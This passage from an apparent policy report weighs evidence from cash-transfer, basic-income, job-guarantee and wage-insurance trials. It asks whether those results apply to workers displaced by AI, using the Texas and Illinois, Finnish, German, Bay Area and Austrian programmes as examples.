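The pilots' employment results apply most directly if displaced workers can find other jobs fairly quickly. In Texas and Illinois, recipients spent longer out of work and did not end up in better jobs. That is a reason to doubt that cash alone would help a displaced bookkeeper find work as good as the job she lost. But she might gain more from a longer search than the trial's participants did, because a specialist has more to lose by taking the first job offered.

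Supporters argue that timing matters more than these averages suggest. In *Right on Time*, Hashash, Tellman and Semery-Palumbo (2026) conclude from a decade of pilots that cash has its largest and most consistent effects when people's lives are changing, such as after the birth of a child, a serious illness, release from prison or leaving foster care. Losing a job is a similar shock, but a new mother and a laid-off accountant need the money for different things, so results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

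OpenResearch describes a recipient, Craig, who broke his leg in a car accident and could not work for two months. He got by on the payments and his mother's support. During that time, the cash replaced lost pay instead of adding to it, as income support for displaced workers would. His story illustrates the benefit well, but a trial would have to follow many people who had lost their earnings to measure it.

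### When some occupations have too few jobs

The Finnish trial is most relevant to a labour market where people want work but employers won't hire them. Its combination of a larger reward for taking a job and looser conditions hardly changed employment in the first year. This suggests that stronger incentives or stricter conditions would do little for workers whose occupation has shrunk unless employers had jobs for them. However, a displaced translator or insurance clerk may find it easier to change occupation than Finland's long-term unemployed.

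Changing occupation often requires training, and the pilots provide little evidence that cash leads many people to train. College enrolment barely rose among participants in Texas and Illinois. People whose old skills have lost their value may have more reason to study than those participants did, but a government that wanted them to retrain would probably need to pay for courses as well as provide income support.

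When one partner loses a job, the other often tries to earn more. In the Texas and Illinois pilots, partners cut their hours when the household received extra money, so a payment to a displaced worker might reduce the pressure on a husband or wife to take a second job. Employment would then be lower than without the payment, though the couple might consider this one of the payment's main benefits.

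### When little paid work is left

In the future Musk describes, it would no longer matter much whether a payment discourages work. The important questions would be whether people had enough to live on and what they did with their time. A tax on wages could not fund the payments for long, because there would be few wages to tax.

If AI displaced many workers, the trials' findings on wellbeing would matter more than those on employment, but they come from societies in which most adults work. Nearly all the German recipients, who reported the most lasting gains, had jobs. No trial shows how people would feel after ten years without work if most of their friends had no jobs either. Being jobless might carry less shame if it were normal, but people could still miss the routine and company of a workplace.

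Finland's trial again comes closest to the situation of workers displaced by AI, since many of its recipients stayed out of work. Their lower use of psychiatric care suggests that support is easier to live with when it has few conditions, although the activation model may explain part of the difference.

### Low earners and displaced office workers

A payment of $12,000 a year equals 40% of the average household income in the Texas and Illinois trial. For a household that used to live on $120,000, it would replace only 10% of its income. A family with a mortgage to match its old salary could not live on the payment alone, so its members would have to find other work, spend their savings or sell the house. Such a payment may therefore discourage well-paid workers from looking for a new job less than the pilots suggest, and it would certainly give them less security.

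The organisers chose low earners because they wanted to reduce poverty. In the San Francisco Bay Area, pilots between 2019 and 2025 received more than $65 million and paid at least 10,000 people. These pilots selected people by income, housing, family type, race or gender, according to press coverage collected by the Economic Security Project. Technology executives had imagined a different purpose for basic income. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, said in 2020 that it would support people financially while they learned how to move into a new world of work.

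The mismatch is smaller for the young workers who seem to be having the most trouble so far. A 23-year-old who cannot find a first office job has no large salary to replace, and may live on an income similar to that of pilot participants. In Texas and Illinois, recipients under 30 seemed to reduce their hours more than older recipients, though the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, cash might lead some young people to wait longer for a first job, and a late start could leave them with less experience.

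Two American non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, run a small programme that gives $1,000 a month for a year to workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. The first group has between 25 and 50 people. Even if the organisers compared 50 recipients with 50 similar workers, they could reliably detect a change in employment only if it was about 28 percentage points or more.

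### The Bay Area payments

In October 2026, a New York Times story on cash payments in the Bay Area became part of the debate about AI. Eli Tan, one of its reporters, said in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) that the newspaper had followed people who received about $1,300 a month for a year, with funding from Google. The three recipients had not lost their jobs to AI, and all of them had previously been homeless, according to California Sun's *Universal income eases burdens in Santa Cruz* (2026).

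One of them, Mikole Weeks, a 27-year-old mother in Santa Cruz, paid for swimming lessons and music classes for her toddler and enrolled in community college. Within three months, her mother and sister had moved in and she was helping to support them too. Tan thought the money had made a great difference to the recipients through small things that do not appear in economic data, such as a child's birthday party at an amusement park. Three people's experiences can show what the money meant to them, but not how it affected employment.

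The payments closely match those in a trial run by Abode Services, a non-profit that houses homeless people. LEO, a research centre at the University of Notre Dame, is evaluating the trial. Its *Cash Transfers and Rapid Re-housing* says families receive $2,000 a month for four months and $1,000 a month for the next eight, an average of $1,333. Single people receive less. Abode also works in Santa Cruz County, with support from the Packard Foundation, and J-PAL North America's *BAE Incubator partner series, part five* confirms that Google's charitable arm backed the project. Abode's trial is therefore probably the programme the newspaper followed.

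Everyone in Abode's trial is leaving a scheme that temporarily pays part of a homeless person's rent. A lottery decides who gets the larger payments and who joins the control group, which receives $50 a month. In *The Impact of Cash Transfers for Rapid Rehousing Clients*, Batistich, Sabety and Sullivan (2024) set out to learn whether the cash prevents people from becoming homeless again. They expected 28% of the control group to become homeless again within a year, and planned a trial large enough to detect a fall of about 9 percentage points.

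Their plan also covers credit scores and changes of address, but not employment, although LEO lists jobs and earnings among the outcomes it hopes to improve. A second trial with Google funding may provide more evidence about work, because its researchers plan to measure employment. Housing Solutions Lab's *Bay Area Thriving Families Study* describes a lottery among 450 families leaving similar schemes, with payments of $1,000 or $50 a month for a year.

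Google gave this money as part of a $1 billion commitment to housing and homelessness in the region, not to prepare for job losses from AI. The results could help a government decide how to keep displaced workers in their homes if some can no longer pay the rent. But the government would learn little from them about what a software tester earning $110,000 would do after losing a job.

### A guaranteed job instead of cash

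Cash payments give displaced workers an income but create jobs only through what people spend, whereas a job guarantee creates jobs directly. A trial in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian town that includes the settlement of Marienthal, guaranteed jobs to long-term unemployed residents.

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports that long-term unemployment nearly disappeared in Gramatneusiedl. Employment rose by about 555 days per eligible worker over the programme. Much of that increase is unsurprising because the programme provided jobs, but ordinary employment and self-employment rose too. The researchers also checked whether people stopped searching for work in order to qualify for a guaranteed job. Newly unemployed people in Gramatneusiedl left unemployment faster than those in a blend of similar towns.

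The Austrian programme cost the public about €220 a month per participant, after subtracting savings on benefits and the income from the work, and raised each participant's income by €153. Participants gained 70 cents in income for each euro of public cost, compared with 93 cents in the German basic income trial. But the Austrian figure leaves out the other benefits of having a job and the free time participants gave up.

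Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, who wrote the comparison and helped to evaluate both trials, see the two policies as complements. They think a guaranteed job helps the long-term unemployed most, while a basic income gives everyone else more freedom and security. That would make cash the better first response for a recently displaced office worker, and a guaranteed job more useful if she were still unemployed a year later.

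The Austrian trial took place in one small town, so its success does not show that a government could find useful work for millions of people. Finding useful work would be even harder if AI could do most of the work. Participants said they gained a sense of shared purpose, which they might not get from a task they knew a machine could do better.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, usually for a limited time. For example, suppose a claims adjuster who earned $80,000 loses her job and can find only one that pays $50,000. A scheme that covers half the gap would give her $15,000 a year if she takes the new job and nothing if she does not. A guaranteed income would pay her the same amount in either case.

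This design suits well-paid workers better than a flat payment does, because the amount depends on how much they have lost. It also rewards them for going back to work. The wage top-ups in Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project were related and raised employment. But they went to long-term welfare recipients and did not depend on previous earnings, so the trial is only indirect evidence about people who have lost good jobs.

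Wage insurance could help most where displaced workers can find jobs but only at lower pay. It might also lead some of them to take the first job available when they would have found a better one by searching longer. It would not help a claims adjuster who cannot get hired at all and would still need cash or a guaranteed job.
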